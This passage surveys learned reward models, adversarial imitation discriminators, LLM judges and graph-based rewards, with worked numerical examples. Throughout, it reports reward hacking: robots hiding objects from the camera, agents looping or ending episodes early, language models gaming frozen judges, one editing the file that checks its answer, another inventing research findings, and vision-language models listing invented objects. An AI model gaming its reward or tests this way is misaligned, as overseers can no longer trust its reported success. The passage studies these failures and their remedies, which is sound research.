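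Zhang and colleagues changed the scene twice while a robot learned to push candy, and twice more while another learned to put away a medicine box. By the end of training, the updated classifiers matched the operator's labels about 96% of the time on the candy task and 91% on the medicine box task, while the original fixed classifiers had fallen to about 46% and 40%. These figures are not independent measures of accuracy, because real successes that the operator did not confirm were counted as failures and the test images could include training images.

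Missing confirmations can distort the reward if they are more common in some conditions than others. Suppose the operator confirms 80% of successes in bright light but only 30% in dim light. A dim image with a 90% chance of showing success then gets a positive label 27% of the time, while a bright image with a 50% chance gets one 40% of the time. The classifier would learn to score the bright image higher, even though it is less likely to show success.

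The robots' performance gives better evidence that updating helped. Under changed lighting, the full system pushed the candy successfully in 93% of attempts and put away the box in 73%. Without the updated classifier, the rates were 70% and 47%. Zhang and colleagues tested one selected policy for each task. They did not report whether robots exploited the fixed classifier, so its errors may have come entirely from the changes in the scene.

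### Task-specific and general judges in 2026

Designers still train separate classifiers for individual tasks. *PAKT* (2026) uses one for each of four assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and fitting a memory card, because success looks different in each. It gives a reward only when the classifier's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) also used a threshold, because its classifier's probabilities were unreliable.

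*GroundedDream* (2026) uses classifiers to reward a robot for attempts that take place only in a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show. The classifiers judged 468 of 500 simulator videos correctly. They accepted 268 of the 276 successes and 24 of the 224 failures (about 11%). The researchers therefore measured final success with the simulator's own signal or in trials on a real robot, so a classifier's mistakes could not inflate the result directly.

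General models such as Robometer may eventually remove the need to train a classifier for every task. But *FailBench* (2026), which tests how well such models judge recorded robot attempts, found them reliable mainly when the failure was clear from which object had moved. When success depended on physical contact, they did little better than chance, and none exceeded 60% balanced accuracy on contact-heavy assembly tasks. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than almost all the general-purpose ones.

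*RoboJev* (2026), an open model that judges success from a task description and a recording, reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings from a low-cost robot arm. Its developers have not yet used it as a training reward.

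## Discriminators that compare an agent with demonstrations

VICE compares an agent's states with examples of the finished task. Adversarial imitation learning compares the agent's behaviour with demonstrations of the whole task, so the agent earns reward for acting like the demonstrator at every step. In both methods the discriminator keeps learning, which helps to remove exploits. But a demonstration records more than the task, including the lighting, the background and the demonstrator's habits. A discriminator can use any of these to recognise a demonstration, so they can affect the reward.

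### How adversarial imitation works

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Like VICE, GAIL alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy, but its positive examples are states from whole demonstrations.

The best possible output has the same form as before. If p_expert(s) is the share of demonstration frames that show state s, and p_agent(s) the share of the agent's frames that do, it is

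D(s) = p_expert(s) / (p_expert(s) + p_agent(s)).

A state that is three times as common in the demonstrations gets 0.75. If the agent matched the demonstrator exactly, every state would get 0.5. Designers turn this output into a reward in several ways:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

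All three rank states in the same order. With the best possible discriminator, the last one equals log(p_expert/p_agent), so it is positive for anything the demonstrator does more often than the agent.

### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

Suppose a lamp is on in 90% of the demonstration frames and 10% of the agent's, perhaps because someone recorded the demonstrations on a different day. The gripper holds the object in 60% of the demonstration frames and 50% of the agent's. A discriminator that used only the lamp would score lit frames at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, while one that used only the grasp would score frames with a grasp at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55. The lamp therefore distinguishes demonstration frames from the agent's much better than the grasp does.

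The best discriminator uses both. If the lamp and the grasp are independent of each other, the reward −log(1 − D) comes out as follows:

| Frame | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, object grasped | 0.92 | 2.47 |
| Bright, no grasp | 0.88 | 2.10 |
| Dim, object grasped | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Dim, no grasp | 0.08 | 0.09 |

If the agent can reach the switch, it will probably learn to turn on the lamp, which is reward hacking. Turning on the lamp raises the reward by more than 2, while grasping the object never adds more than 0.37. The exploit should not last, though, because once the lamp is on in most of the agent's frames too, the discriminator can no longer use it to tell them apart from the demonstrations.

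If the agent can't reach the switch, most of its frames are dim, and grasping the object adds only 0.04. The agent may then fail to learn the task, but this isn't hacking, because its reward stays low whatever it does. The reward log D − log(1 − D) would in theory avoid this problem, because grasping would add 0.41 in either light. But a real network that can already classify 90% of frames by the lamp may learn little about the grasp.

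*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) illustrates the case where the agent controls the cue that the discriminator uses. Image classifiers sometimes tell cows from camels by the background instead of the animal. A camera operator rewarded by such a classifier might end up filming scenery with no animal in it.

### Memorised blocks and a constraint on the discriminator

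Irrelevant cues matter more as the agent improves, because success no longer distinguishes the demonstrator from the agent. Żołna, Reed and colleagues studied this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), using simulated robot arms that lifted, stacked and inserted objects. They collected 100 human demonstrations for each task and trained a discriminator on camera images.

In one test, the robot had to lift a red block, and the researchers added a blue and a green block that it could ignore. The discriminator memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a demonstration without checking whether the robot had lifted anything. When the researchers started the agent's episodes from the same positions as the demonstrations, this clue became useless and the agent learned much better. In another test, they made the gripper a different colour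 in the demonstrations than in the agent's episodes.

Their method, TRAIL, uses frames that should contain no information about the task. The simplest choice is the first ten frames of each episode, before the robot has done much. If the discriminator can tell early demonstration frames from early agent frames, it must be using something irrelevant. Let G be the usual GAIL objective, which is higher when the discriminator separates two sets of frames well. TRAIL trains the discriminator to maximise

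G(demonstrations, agent) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(early demonstration frames, early agent frames),

where the bracket is 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly and 0 otherwise. At 80% accuracy on the early frames, for example, training pushes the discriminator to forget what separates them. The penalty switches off when accuracy falls below 50%.

Żołna and colleagues also ended training episodes early when the discriminator's score stayed high. This kept successes rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator could still use success to recognize demonstrations. They did this for both methods in the table below. An agent earns one point for each step in which the task is complete, up to 200, and each figure is the best average score in the first 12 hours of training.

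| Task | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the red block | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | about 30 | about 180 |

The constraint made a very large difference with the extra blocks but little difference without them. All these agents also trained with data augmentation, which randomly changes the brightness, cropping and rotation of images. The constraint was not enough by itself, since TRAIL without augmentation scored only about 10 with the extra blocks. TRAIL also learned to lift the block when the gripper colour differed, while GAIL's performance declined.

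Żołna and colleagues tested the discriminators on 25 demonstrations held out of training. GAIL's discriminator scored its training demonstrations near 1 but the held-out ones below 0.5, so it classified the held-out ones as the agent's work. TRAIL's discriminator gave both sets similar scores. Designers can run the same check if they have enough demonstrations to keep a few out of training.

The researchers also simulated a discriminator that relied entirely on an irrelevant cue, by giving every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame 0. Agents still reached about half of TRAIL's score on the plain lifting task, because their training data included the rewarded demonstrations. With the extra blocks, these agents scored below 5. Partial success on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned the task.

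In these experiments, the reward stopped guiding the agent, but the agent did not collect high rewards for the wrong behaviour. The method also depends on irrelevant cues being visible in the early frames. If a human demonstrator moves more smoothly than the robot, the difference may appear only in later frames, and the constraint would miss it.

### Treating the agent's attempts as unlabelled

Like VICE, GAIL labels even the agent's successes as negative examples. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that this is why an adversarial discriminator may give low rewards to real successes. They connect this to the opposite problem in fixed reward models, which may give high rewards to unfamiliar failures. In both cases, they treat the agent's experience as an unlabelled mixture of good and bad examples.

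Let η be the assumed share of successes among the agent's states. For any set of states, let L₁ be the average of −log D, the loss when the correct output is 1, and let L₀ be the average of −log(1 − D), the loss when it is 0. If the agent's successes look like the demonstrations, the loss on its failures can be worked out without knowing which states are failures:

(1 − η) · L₀(failures) = L₀(agent) − η · L₀(demonstrations).

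The discriminator's full loss is

η · L₁(demonstrations) + max(−β, L₀(agent) − η · L₀(demonstrations)),

where β is a small tolerance, at least 0.

Suppose η is 0.5. A good discriminator outputs 0.9 for every success, including the agent's, and 0.1 for every failure. The difference inside the maximum is 1.20 − 1.15 = 0.05, which is half the loss on failures, as it should be. A discriminator that has learned to recognise the demonstrator outputs 0.9 for demonstrations and 0.1 for everything the agent does. The difference becomes 0.11 − 1.15 ≈ −1.05. The average loss on real failures cannot be negative, so a negative difference reveals the mistake. When the difference falls below −β, the algorithm reverses the update for this term, which brings the outputs for demonstrations and agent closer together.

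For a fixed reward model, the discriminator learns which states resemble the labeled ones. The agent receives the model's reward for a state s if the discriminator's output D(s) is above 0.5, and no reward otherwise.

Xu and Denil tested both versions on a simulated two-legged walker and a robot arm that lifted a toy banana or stacked cubes. They ran each method five times and published learning curves instead of tables. On the walker, all the adversarial methods came close to the expert's performance. On lifting, the new loss came close to the expert's performance and beat GAIL. GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations as training on this task went on, while the discriminator trained with the new loss kept accepting all of them. On stacking, the new loss fell short of the best possible performance but did much better than GAIL, whose discriminator began to overfit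 after about 10 million steps.

Agents clearly gamed the fixed reward models. The walker held a walking pose without moving. The lifting robot dropped the banana while its gripper was outside the camera's view. The stacking robot hid all the objects from the camera. In each case, the recording shows a high predicted reward even though the task failed. With the discriminator added, the reward disappeared when the walker stopped or the view became unfamiliar. Taking the lowest score from several fixed models helped the walker at first, but its performance later declined because all of the models made unreliable predictions. Xu and Denil show one example for each task and do not say how common such behaviour was.

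In the lifting task, low values of η made the discriminator reject nearly everything, high values made it accept nearly everything, and 0.5 worked best. Xu and Denil kept η fixed, although the true share of successes rises during training. The loss also doesn't specify which of the agent's states to accept. That depends on the patterns the network tends to learn, so the discriminator could accept a convincing exploit.

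### Penalising cues that vary between demonstrators

Ovinnikov and Buhmann try to remove irrelevant cues without collecting frames that isolate them. They start from the idea that a feature that really matters should predict success equally well across different sources of data, such as different demonstrators. For each source e, let L_e(w) be the discriminator's loss when its raw output is multiplied by w. They add the penalty

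λ · (dL_e/dw at w = 1)²,

where λ sets its strength. The penalty is zero if making the discriminator more or less confident would not reduce its loss on that source.

Suppose the lamp is on in 90% of one demonstrator's frames and 60% of another's. Confidence that suits the first demonstrator is too high for the second, so the discriminator is penalised for relying on the lamp. But if the lamp is on equally often for every demonstrator, the same confidence suits them all and there is no penalty. The discriminator could likewise rely on a gripper's unusual colour without penalty if the colour is the same in every demonstration.

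They added the penalty to GAIL and to AIRL, a related method that uses the reward log D − log(1 − D). They tested both methods on four simulated walking and running tasks with two training algorithms, and the average score rose with the penalty in all 16 comparisons. GAIL's score for a four-legged robot rose from 2,163 to 4,291 with one algorithm, though the standard deviations were above 1,200. A more ordinary penalty on the discriminator's gradients scored higher than theirs in one of the 16.

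The results were weaker in a navigation task designed to include different kinds of demonstration. The penalty improved the average score in only 16 of the 32 settings that Ovinnikov and Buhmann report for this task, though they describe its effect as consistently positive. They did not measure reward hacking, and they say its link to irrelevant cues still needs to be established.

### Rewards that depend on how long an episode lasts

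A discriminator that ignores irrelevant cues can still teach the wrong behaviour through the sign of its reward. After an episode ends, the agent effectively receives zero reward. An agent that earns a positive reward at every step, as with −log(1 − D), therefore gives up future reward by finishing the task. If the reward is always negative, as with log D, the agent can avoid further penalties by ending the episode.

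Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, explain the positive case with two states and a goal. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives the move from 1 to 2 an output of 0.5, because it makes up half of the moves on both paths. It gives the move to the goal 2/3 and the move back 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards are:

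| Path | Rewards at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.69, 1.10 | 1.78 |
| Agent with a loop | 0.69, 0, 0.69, 1.10 | 2.44 |

The discriminator correctly gives no reward for moving back, but the agent still gains reward by going around the loop. The navigation agents that circled their goal exploited a similar gap, which potential-based shaping closed by penalizing them for moving away.

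With the reward log D, an agent that imitates a walking robot perfectly gets −0.69 at every step, or −693 over 1,000 steps without discounting. An agent that falls over after ten steps, with a discriminator output of 0.1 at each, gets −23 if the fall ends the episode, so falling is much the better choice. The reward log D − log(1 − D) can be positive or negative, but most rewards are negative early in training because the discriminator recognises the agent easily. Kostrikov and colleagues say that agents therefore often learn to end episodes early.

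One experiment tested how much an agent can learn from the sign of the reward alone. An untrained discriminator output 0.5 for everything, so a simulated hopping robot earned a reward of 0.69 for every step it stayed upright. The robot saw no demonstrations but still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than a robot trained to copy the demonstrated actions directly. An imitation method can therefore look successful on such a task without learning much from its demonstrations.

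Agents trained with the same reward, −log(1 − D), failed completely on tasks where speed mattered, even with 600 human demonstrations. In these tasks, a simulated arm had to touch one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. The incentive to delay would produce such failures, but the results include only task success, not how much reward the failing agents collected.

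The remedy is to let the discriminator judge the end of the episode too. Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward r_a for this state from the demonstrations and the agent's attempts. The return from the final step T becomes

r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_a + γ² r_a + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_a / (1 − γ).

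Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.5 for the absorbing state in the example above, so that r_a is 0.69, and its other outputs stay the same. The looping agent gains 0.66 from the loop but loses about 1.35 in discounted reward by arriving two steps later. With this change, the arm quickly learned both tasks from the human demonstrations.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the fix has practical drawbacks, because it turns short episodes into endless ones and requires changes to the simulator. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) instead proposes a different reward function, and reports better results than earlier GAIL methods on tasks with one or several possible end states.

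### Language models trained to resemble reference answers

Since 2025, researchers have used discriminators to train language models on reference answers written by people or by stronger models. The model writes an answer, and the discriminator, often called a judge or critic, scores how closely the answer resembles a reference.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its written responses. When they froze the discriminator before training the small model, the model began to game it after about 300 steps. Its responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and no longer resembled GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no sign of gaming over thousands of steps. Their evidence is mainly response length, so they could have missed a less visible exploit.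 They also chose the saved models for their main results partly by whether the responses had an acceptable length.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes a frozen judge that failed in a different way. A model wrote abstracts of research papers and earned a reward when Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to pick the real abstract from a pair, picked the model's. The researchers told Haiku, but not the model, that the real abstracts were medical or biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and their variety recovered after an early drop. That judge was also a different model and scored abstracts one at a time, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

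A discriminator can rely on irrelevant cues even if it keeps learning. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a reward that combined a quality score and a discriminator's output to train a model to write stories. When the discriminator was given the full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The model could control this length, which swung up and down during training. Training became steadier when the discriminator was given short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

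Learning to resemble good answers does not always make a model's own answers more correct. In another experiment by Damani and colleagues, a model had to fix bugs in computer programs. Trained only on the discriminator's output, it learned to make small edits like those of human programmers, but it did not fix more bugs. An edit's size is easier to see in an example than its correctness.

Bou and colleagues got much better results on three tasks where they could check the answers. They used the checks only for testing, so these show whether the judge's reward led to correct answers. The judges had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters (B):

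| Task | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Exact check as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% |
| Reaching a target number with code | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) | 85.8% |
| Working out chemical formulas | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) | 67.9% |

Larger judges helped on every task. The answers were short and rigidly formatted, which left little room to imitate style. The comparison with exact checks somewhat favours the judges, because the researchers trained those models for longer. On chemical formulas, training the model to reproduce the reference answers did best, at 94.5%.

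*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used a critic that compares the model's answer with an expert's and can label them a tie. The model reached 54.4% accuracy on a similar number puzzle, compared with 57.7% for training with an exact check. On harder mathematics, the largest model reached 57.5%, compared with 66.2%. The paper doesn't report a separate rate of gaming, so the gap could come from exploits or from a less informative reward.

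Damani and colleagues measured gaming directly in a version of the number puzzle that lets the model edit the file that tests its answer. They compared the share of answers that passed the model's version of the file with the share that passed the original. Training on the test result alone produced a gap of more than 96 percentage points. When they multiplied the test result by the discriminator's output, the gap fell to 1 point and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly around step 30 and then almost disappeared, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it, even though 10% of the reference answers also cheated. Because the model was exploiting the test, the result shows that a discriminator can discourage gaming of another reward, but not that the discriminator itself is hard to game. Bou and colleagues used the same puzzle with the judge as the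 only reward and saw little tampering, but give no rate.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, filled half of each discriminator training batch with older answers, much as one version of VICE keeps all the states an agent has visited. This was meant to keep the discriminator able to detect old mistakes. Chat quality improved by an average of 1 to 2 percentage points, and the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. The researchers did not measure whether models gamed the discriminator less.

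Other methods change the training labels. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert text as good and all of the model's text as bad teaches a critic to recognise style. Its method therefore labels the model's reasoning as positive when the final answer agrees with the expert's, and adds expert reasoning with deliberate errors as negative examples. Like Xu and Denil's loss, this lets the agent's successes count as positive examples, but it needs a reference answer.

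Some tasks have no such check. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone. People with or studying for a biomedical PhD saw a real and a generated abstract side by side, and mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Five language models made that mistake 35% of the time. Later in training, the abstracts began to describe preliminary findings that supported the proposed research. The model had no research results, so it must have invented these findings. The judge rewarded abstracts that read like real proposals, whether or not the findings existed.

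## Rewards that match graphs of objects and relations

A discriminator can separate demonstrations from an agent's attempts by irrelevant details such as the lighting or the colour of a gripper. Designers can remove many of these details by turning each image into a graph before comparing it with the target. The graph keeps the objects and the relations between them but leaves out most of their appearance. Researchers have used graph rewards to train robots to move objects and vision-language models to describe scenes. The clearest case of gaming comes from the vision-language models, which listed many invented objects, raising the chance that some would match real ones.

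### A reward learned from boxes

In *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) trained robots from videos of people reaching for a target, pushing objects and putting a peg in a box. Because the videos looked very different from the robot's simulator, their method, GraphIRL, reduces every frame to bounding boxes.

A standard detector draws a box around the person's hand and each object. Each box becomes a node in a graph, described by the positions of two opposite corners and its distances from the other boxes. Every node connects to every other node. An interaction network, a neural network that processes objects in pairs, then turns the graph into an embedding. If oᵢ describes object i, the network computes

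fᵢ = A(B(oᵢ) + Σⱼ C(oᵢ, oⱼ)),

where A, B and C are small neural networks and the sum covers all the other objects. B processes the object alone, and C processes it together with one other object. The embedding of the whole graph, ψ, is the average of fᵢ over all the objects.

The network learns from the order of events, without labels. The method takes a frame from one video, finds the frame in a second video with the closest embedding, and then finds the frame in the first video that is closest to that one. Training reduces the squared difference between the starting and ending frame numbers. If the search starts at frame 20 and returns to frame 26, the loss is 36. The network therefore learns to give similar embeddings to the same stage of a task in different videos.

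The robot's reward is

r(s) = −‖ψ(s) − g‖² / c,

where ψ(s) is the embedding of the current scene, g is a goal embedding that combines the last frames of all the videos, and c is the average distance between the videos' first and last frames. GraphIRL is therefore a graph method and an embedding method at once. It never checks whether a particular relation in the target holds in the scene.

### How well the robots did

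In simulation, the robot pushed a cube to its goal in 83% of attempts with GraphIRL. It succeeded in 51% with a hand-written reward based on the cube's true distance from the goal. With XIRL, an earlier method that aligns videos in the same way but uses whole images, it succeeded in 19%. Kumar and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 15 trials for each task and reward:

| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
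|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 27% | 47% | 60% |
| Reaching | 26% | 93% | 86% |
| Peg in box | 6% | 60% | 53% |

On each task, GraphIRL and the hand-written reward differ by only one or two successes, which could easily be chance.

In simulated pushing, the cube's distance from the goal stays the same until the arm touches the cube, so the hand-written reward doesn't guide the arm to it. GraphIRL's goal embedding also reflects where the hand is relative to the object, which may guide the approach. GraphIRL's larger lead in this task therefore doesn't show that a graph measures success better than the true distance does. In the other two tasks, moving the arm changes the hand-written reward immediately, and GraphIRL had no advantage on the real robot. In a second pushing simulator, the hand-written reward did better, with 61% success against GraphIRL's 46%.

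A simple two-dimensional game, in which the agent had to sweep blocks into a goal area, gives better evidence about appearance. When the blocks in the demonstrations looked like those in the agent's environment, GraphIRL and XIRL did about equally well. Kumar and colleagues then kept the demonstrations plain but varied the colour, shape, size and orientation of the agent's blocks. An agent shaped like a long stick succeeded 99% of the time with GraphIRL and 56% with XIRL. For an agent with a gripper, the figures were 58% and 35%. Most of GraphIRL's advantage over XIRL therefore seems to come from ignoring appearance.

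Robots may have done poorly with XIRL because it gave them too little guidance, not because they gamed it, since its scores for successful attempts were low. But in one failed push, XIRL's score rose even though the cube had not moved towards the goal, and a robot could exploit a mistake like that. GraphIRL's score showed no progress in the same push. The comparison covers only one failure for each task, and those failures did not come from a trained policy.

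### No detector to fool

GraphIRL used an object detector only on the human videos. While the robot trained, it took the bounding boxes from the simulator's record of each object's position, so the robot could not earn reward by hiding an object from the detector or making its own arm look like part of the target.

Kumar and colleagues report no gaming, but their setup left little room for it. They counted a push as successful if the cube ended within 10 centimetres of the goal, and the reward also depended mainly on positions, so a robot that scored well would usually have succeeded. GraphIRL therefore provides little direct evidence about whether a robot would game a graph built from its own cameras. Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier robot, by Sieb and colleagues, that did build a graph from its observations at each step and acted to bring it closer to a demonstration's graph. A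 robot trained that way could be rewarded for any action that made its graph falsely resemble the demonstration's.

### What boxes and distances leave out

A box in an image has no depth coordinate. If a robot holds a mug in front of a shelf, the boxes around the mug and the shelf can overlap just as they would if the mug were on the shelf. The Stanford robot arm stopped in such positions, lined up with its target but at the wrong distance from the camera.

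Boxes also give little information about contact. The box around a gripper overlaps the box around a cube whether the fingers are holding the cube or just beside it. Boxes don't reliably show orientation either, since a cup has the same box upside down. And a GraphIRL node contains no name or colour, so the graph alone can't show which of two equal-sized cubes has reached the goal. The simulator kept track of which cube was which during training. On a real robot, the detector would have to do this, and a reward that confused the cubes could teach the robot to move the wrong one.

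Designers can put more information in the graph. Zhang, Gwiazda and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoGraph*, train vision-language models to describe how a scene changes when someone acts on it. Their graphs include the states of objects, such as open or closed, and a three-dimensional position for the centre of each object. The reward for a position is

exp(−½(d_uv/σ_uv)² − ½(d_z/σ_z)²),

where d_uv is the error within the image, d_z is the error in depth, and the two σ values set how much error the designer tolerates. A position that is perfect in the image but wrong in depth by twice the tolerance earns exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 instead of 1. A reward based on flat boxes could have given it full marks. Centres still do not show which way up an object is.

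Performance also depends on which relations the graph includes. *MomaGraph* (Ju, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a graph of a household scene and then plan a task from it. The model answered 71.6% of the paper's test questions correctly when trained on both spatial relations and functional ones, such as which knob controls a burner, compared with 59.9% when trained only on spatial relations. But a model has to extract every added relation from images, and a robot training on the resulting graphs could learn to cause extraction errors.

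### Scoring a graph that a model writes

In the second use of graph rewards, the agent only describes the scene. *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model called R1-SGG to list the objects in a photograph, with a bounding box for each, and the relations between them. Each relation has three parts, such as "person", "wearing" and "helmet". The model writes eight graphs for each photograph, and training reinforces those that score above the average of the eight.

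To score a graph, a program has to match its objects to those in a human-made reference. Programs commonly use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total mismatch. In R1-SGG, the mismatch of a pair depends on how different the labels are, how far apart the box coordinates are, and how little the boxes overlap. Overlap usually means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

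Suppose a model lists two objects, A and B, and the reference contains a cup and a bowl. The costs might be:

| | Cup | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A fits the cup best, but pairing them leaves B with the bowl, for a total cost of 1.0. Pairing A with the bowl and B with the cup has a total cost of 0.5, so the algorithm chooses that. The one-to-one rule also prevents a model from earning credit for the same cup ten times. This matters because vision-language models sometimes repeat themselves even before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues show one that lists a single box as "desk.9", "desk.10" and "desk.11".

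All three rewards tested are based on recall, the share of the reference that the model finds. Hard Recall counts a relation only if all three labels are exactly right and both boxes have an IoU above 0.5. A relaxed version gives partial credit for similar labels. Soft Recall uses the one-to-one pairing and gives partial credit for both labels and boxes, then adds up the scores of the matched objects and divides by the number of objects in the reference.

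On a standard set of photographs, reinforcement learning with Hard Recall cut the larger model's rate of invalid outputs from 39.5% to 0.1% and raised its recall from 9.6% to 23.8%. The three rewards led to similar overall recall, between 21.9% and 24.1%. But when Chen and colleagues averaged recall over the types of relation, so that rare types counted as much as common ones, Hard Recall reached 11.4% and Soft Recall only 5.6%. They conclude that a reward should match the measure used for evaluation, even if it gives less frequent feedback.

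Here, though, both the reward and the evaluation ignore anything extra that the model lists. Suppose a photograph contains three objects. One model lists three boxes, two of them right. Another lists 60 boxes, and three of them happen to match:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 boxes, 2 right | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 60 boxes, 3 right | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Precision is the share of listed objects that are right, and F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A reward based on recall gives the 60 boxes a higher score. One-to-one matching does not prevent this, because the 57 surplus boxes do not change the reward. In R1-SGG, only the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer restricts how many objects the model can list.

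*SceneGraphVLM* (Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin, 2026) later measured R1-SGG's precision on another set of photographs. R1-SGG's average recall for relations was 0.364, but its precision was only 0.105, so about nine in ten of the relations it listed did not match the reference. Using a language model to accept synonyms raised precision only to 0.117. These results are consistent with a model that has learned to list too many relations, but they don't prove that the recall reward caused this, because the paper did not measure the same model's precision before reinforcement learning. Some of the unmatched relations may also be real ones that the annotators left out of the reference.

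### Models that listed invented objects

The direct evidence of gaming comes from Batra, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialThinker*. They trained vision-language models to answer multiple-choice questions about photographs, such as which of two things is closer to the camera. Before answering, the model writes a scene graph. At first, the reward covered only the format and the final answer. Batra and colleagues then added a reward for placing boxes accurately:

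R_spatial = (1/|M|) · Σ CIoU(listed box, reference box),

where M is the set of pairs from the Hungarian algorithm and the sum covers those pairs. CIoU, or complete IoU, starts from ordinary IoU and subtracts something for boxes that are far apart or differently shaped. It therefore gives some guidance even when two boxes do not overlap.

The models learned to list many boxes in different places, including boxes for objects that did not exist. The algorithm then picked out those that happened to fit. If a random box has a 2% chance of fitting a particular object well, the chance that at least one box fits is 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6% with three boxes and 70% with sixty.

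A model can also raise its score by leaving out objects it would match poorly, because the formula averages only over matched pairs. If a model can place three objects with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, it gets 0.6 for listing all three and 0.9 for listing only the first. Batra and colleagues report the flooding but not this shortcut.

They tested how the changes to the reward affected accuracy on questions held out of training:

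| Reward and data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Format and answer | 74.9% |
| Box placement added | 23.7% |
| Count reward added | 61.7% |
| Relevant objects only, and box reward only for correct answers | 76.3% |
| Same reward, with checked questions | 87.9% |

The questions have four options, so the model with the box reward did no better than guessing. Batra and colleagues say that the box reward was inflated in this run, but the comparison lists only accuracy. The pattern otherwise meets the test for reward hacking, since the model produced what the box reward rewarded while its answers got much worse.

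The final version of the reward, which gives 0.5 for a correct answer and 0.2 for perfect boxes, does not explain the drop in accuracy. With those weights, the drop would lower the reward by about 0.26 on average, while raising the box score from 0 to 1 would add only 0.20. The early run may have used different weights, or training may have settled on a policy that was poor even by the reward it was trained on, which Skalse and colleagues note can happen.

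### Counting, filtering and ordering

Batra and colleagues' first remedy was to reward the model for listing the right number of things. If n is the number of objects listed and n* the number in the reference, the score for objects is

max(0, 1 − |n − n*| / n*).

When the reference has three objects, listing three earns 1, listing four earns 0.67, and listing six or more earns 0. A similar score covers relations. The combined count reward weights objects at 0.7 and relations at 0.3, and is worth at most 0.2.

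In the final reward, a model that already lists the right number of objects would lose 0.14 by flooding, and would have to raise its average box score by more than 0.7 to make up for it. But the penalty stops growing at six boxes in the example, so a model that has already listed six can list sixty without losing more reward. The count reward also doesn't depend on whether the objects are real, so three invented objects earn the same as three correct ones.

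Adding it raised accuracy by 38 percentage points, but the result was still worse than with no box reward. Batra and colleagues attribute this to the reference graphs, which covered the whole photograph and so encouraged the model to describe everything in it. They therefore removed from the graphs every object not named in the question. For a question about a dog and a bench, only dogs and benches remain.

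They also make some rewards depend on others. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing. Otherwise, the model earns the count reward and the answer reward, but it earns the box reward only if the answer is correct, so good boxes can no longer compensate for a wrong answer. The count reward is still needed because a model could pad its list when it answers correctly.

Batra and colleagues added the filtering and the ordering together, so their results do not show how much each helped. With both, accuracy reached 76.3%, only 1.4 points above the version without a graph reward. On 692 test questions, that is about ten more correct answers, which could be chance. The repairs clearly stopped the collapse, but this comparison does not show that rewarding the graph improved the answers.

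Other results suggest that it did. With the checked questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full reward averaged 70.5% across 14 sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for one rewarded only for format and answers. Batra and colleagues give the full model's accuracy on their own questions as 92.8% in one place and 84.7% in another, so small differences on those questions are hard to interpret.

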